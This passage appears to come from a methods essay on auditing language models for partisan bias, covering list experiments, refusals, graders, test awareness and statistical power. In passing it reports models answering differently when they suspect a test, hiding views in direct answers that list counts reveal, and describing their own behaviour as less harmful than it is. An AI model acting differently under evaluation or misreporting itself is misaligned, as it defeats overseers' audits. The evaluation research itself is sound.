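Survey respondents who have already rated a leader may feel less need to express that opinion in their next answer. The audit could similarly have the model rate the governor before it assigns credit. If F falls, the credit scores given without a prior rating may have included a general opinion of the governor, which the separate rating now captures.

This is probably the weakest arm. As far as anyone knows, a model has no frustration to express, and its rating stays in the conversation while it writes the next answer. After giving a Republican 4 out of 10, it may assign little credit to be consistent. A control group should therefore rate something irrelevant first, such as the state's scenery. For an invented governor, the model also has almost nothing except the party to base a rating on, so asking for one could increase F by drawing attention to the party.

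List experiments are easier to adapt. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. Each model saw four statements, two true and two false, and reported only how many it agreed with. In another 100 runs, the list also included a sensitive statement, such as that torture can sometimes be justified. Adding any of the four sensitive statements raised the counts from Claude and Gemini, although Claude endorsed none of them when asked directly and Gemini endorsed only the one about mass surveillance. GPT-5's counts mostly matched its direct answers.

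Chupilkin also added "The Sun rises in the West" as a placebo, and the counts didn't change. This shows that the models weren't just giving higher numbers for longer lists. But they could still have counted every statement that wasn't absurd, including a cautious claim about what can "sometimes" be justified. A debatable but harmless statement would be a better check.

For the audit, the extra statement might be that Calder's hiring credit caused most of the fall in unemployment. Suppose the average count is 2.00 without this statement, 2.60 with it when the governor is a Democrat, and 2.40 with it when the governor is a Republican. The implied rates of agreement are 60% and 40%. If the model agrees 50% of the time for both parties when asked directly, it may be suppressing an asymmetry in its direct answers, or it may just be bad at counting. A model that reasons before it answers can also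 go through the statements one by one, and its reasoning then reveals the answer that the count was meant to hide.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Strangers to Themselves*, where they asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Where direct questions failed, a list experiment also found nothing.

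Their results are also a reason not to rely on asking a model whether it favours a party. When the 12 models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost unrelated to what they did (a correlation of 0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when models could see the exact test questions, but they predicted their behaviour about as well when asked about AI systems in general. They also reported less harmful behaviour when the question was about themselves.

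### Questions with a right answer

Some answers are too obviously false to be honest mistakes, as when people looked at photographs of two inauguration crowds and said the smaller one was larger. The audit can test for this kind of error by giving the model the unemployment figures for both groups of counties and asking only which group had the larger fall. If the model answers correctly for Democrats and wrongly for Republicans, a reasonable prior can't explain the difference, because the question doesn't involve causes.

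Capable models will probably get nearly all of these right. That would show that the label doesn't stop them from reading a table, but they could still give the parties unequal credit for what the table shows.

A harder test would use real policies with well-established effects. The model could judge the policies in He's collection, with the enacting party truthfully named in some prompts and omitted in others. If naming the party moves the answers away from the published findings, the label is making the model less accurate. This test also shows whether a model answers causal questions well enough for its verdicts to be informative. On He's directional questions, where random guessing would be right a third of the time, GPT-5.2 was right 94% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 52%.

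One of He's prompts included a statement that some analysts thought the policy had made no meaningful difference. Accuracy on the directional questions fell from 72% with the plain question to 34% with this prompt. A stray opinion in a vignette could therefore have a larger effect than the party label, so the vignettes should contain no opinions.

### Counting refusals

Many audits throw out refusals before scoring. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and Gunes, 2026) examined what this removes from two sets of 360 replies about people of different nationalities. All the refusals came from one of the three models, which refused prompts about North Koreans about twice as often as prompts about Americans. When the refusals were put back, a word-based measure scored them as free of bias, which made the gap between nationalities look smaller. None of the seven measures detected the difference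 in refusal rates.

The audit should report refusal rates separately for each party and work out how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose the model refuses to assess good outcomes in 5% of runs for Democrats and 15% for Republicans, and the answers it does give average 62 and 54. If each missing score could be anything from 0 to 100, the full average is between 58.9 and 63.9 for Democrats and between 45.9 and 60.9 for Republicans. The 8-point gap in credit could then be anything from −2 to +18. These assumptions are extreme, but they show that even a modest number of refusals can leave the direction of a gap uncertain.

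Fuller vignettes may reduce refusals. In Barmettler's test on Swiss referendums, Gemini refused 98% of the time when given a brief question in German, but only 13% of the time when given the full context.

### Whether the model suspects a test

A fictional state with neat statistics and a question about percentages looks like a test. A model that recognises it as one may take more care to treat the parties equally than it would with an ordinary user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* compares this kind of problem to the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because researchers are watching them.

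Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on harmful medical advice and tested whether this changed their answers to unrelated questions, such as whether they would turn down more resources than they needed. To check whether suspicion of being tested affected the results, Kaplan had two other models rate how much each question looked like a test. The change was as clear on the most test-like questions as on the rest, though Kaplan couldn't rule out that suspicion had some effect.

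The audit could use the same ratings to compare F for the most and least test-like vignettes. It could also rewrite some vignettes as messages from ordinary users, such as someone preparing for a town meeting. If F is 1 in the formal version and 7 in the message, the formal version poorly predicts what users get. The model might respond differently to text that looks like a test. It might also be responding to the political views associated with people who go to town meetings, so the messages should vary in other ways too.

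Kaplan's results are also a reason to run the audit with the model's reasoning on and off. After training on data that was 75% harmful, one model showed no clear change when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, it gave the desirable answer about 30 percentage points less often than a model trained only on good advice. Partisan asymmetry might not behave the same way, but many services reduce or switch off reasoning to save money, and an audit run only with reasoning on wouldn't cover their users.

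### Choosing a grader

A simple program can read the percentages, so the main estimate doesn't need a grader. The written explanations do need one, because a researcher may want to know, for instance, whether a reply credits the governor, the national economy or nobody in particular.

The choice of grader can determine the result. In 2019 Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal studied economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. Human coders recorded whom each news item held responsible, and Russian officials were about 24 percentage points more likely to appear in good news than in bad. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) had eight language models code the same news items and repeated the analysis with each model's coding. Some models reproduced the original finding, but coding by Gemma-3-27B or Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it, making officials appear more likely to be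 blamed for bad news than credited for good news.

The data and analysis were the same each time, and the models ran at temperature zero, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. Pairs of coders disagreed on 29% to 66% of the items. Deciding whether a news report implicitly credits someone is hard, and the models seem to have applied systematically different criteria. A grader would have to make almost the same judgement about a governor.

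Yang and Wang also ran a simulation that shows why choosing the most accurate grader isn't enough. The true effect in their medical data was 1.0. A coder that was right 85% of the time and made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two other coders were right about 94% of the time, but their errors were concentrated in one group of patients, and their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43. Likewise, a grader that occasionally misses credit given to Republicans could distort an audit's results more than a less accurate one that errs equally often for both parties.

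For this reason, people should code a sample of replies for each party, and the researcher should compare the grader's errors for Democrats with its errors for Republicans. The grader could have high overall agreement with the human coders even if its errors all favoured one side. Yang and Wang recommend repeating the analysis with several models. *Poli-Bias* did this with a second judge and hid the countries' names from both judges, which had only a minor effect on the scores. If the sign of the result depends on the grader, the researcher should report that instead of picking one grader's result.

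### Supporting a claim of no asymmetry

A badly designed audit can easily miss a real asymmetry. With only four vignettes, the standard error is about 5, so even a true F of 7 would usually go undetected. Kaplan describes several checks that make a claim of "no difference" more convincing, and they also apply to party labels.

One is to compare two batches of runs with identical prompts. The true difference is zero, so an audit that regularly finds one has something wrong with it. Another is to create a known bias and see whether the audit detects it. Kaplan did this by training models on different amounts of harmful advice. A cheaper version would be to instruct the model to favour Democratic governors by about 5 points and check that F rises by roughly that much. (A model may not follow the instruction exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

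Kaplan also reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For 40 vignettes with a standard error of 1.6 points, that is about 4.5 points. Halving the smallest detectable change would take about 160 vignettes.

The researcher can then calculate how large an asymmetry the data still allow. Suppose a different model has an F of 0.5. The 90% confidence interval is 0.5 ± 2.6, or from −2.1 to 3.1, so the audit supports the claim that average favouritism is no more than about 3 points in either direction. The researcher must judge how much favouritism is acceptable, and should set that limit before seeing the results. This model passes if the limit is 5 points, but with ten vignettes and the same F, the interval would run from −4.7 to 5.7 and the model would not pass.

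A small average can hide large asymmetries on individual policies. If F averages zero but has a standard deviation of 10 across vignettes, about six in ten policies have an asymmetry of more than 5 points in either direction. People ask about one policy at a time, so the audit should report the spread along with the average.

The table lists some possible results of the audit and what they might mean. A positive gap in credit favours the Democrats, while a positive gap in blame disadvantages them.

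| Result | Possible readings | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Credit +8, blame −6, but both near zero with a trial | The model uses party to fill in missing details, with or without good reason | Whether truthful party labels improve its forecasts |
| Credit +8, blame −6, even with a trial | Unequal weight for the same evidence, or a very strong prior | Larger trials, and questions that only require reading the table |
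| Credit +8, blame +8 | A belief that Democrats' policies matter more, or a habit of giving higher numbers with that label | Trials in which the policy had no effect |
| F falls when the prompt requests accuracy | Better judgement, or an effort to look impartial | Whether answers move towards the correct percentages |
| F appears in list counts but not in direct answers | A suppressed verdict, or poor counting | A debatable but harmless placebo statement |
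| F is larger in messages from ordinary users | Suspicion of a test in the formal version, or accommodation of the user | Messages that vary who is asking |
| Equal scores but unequal refusals | Reluctance to judge one party, which may hide a gap in the scores | Fuller vignettes, and limits on what the missing scores could be |
| Unequal credit in the explanations with one grader only | A biased grader, or one that notices what the others miss | Human coding of replies about each party |
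| F near zero, but very different across policies | Opposite asymmetries that cancel out | More vignettes on each kind of policy |
| The 90% interval for F lies within a limit set in advance, the audit detects a known bias, and refusals are equal | No average favouritism above that limit, for this model and policies like these | Repeating the audit with new vignettes, other wordings, and reasoning on and off |
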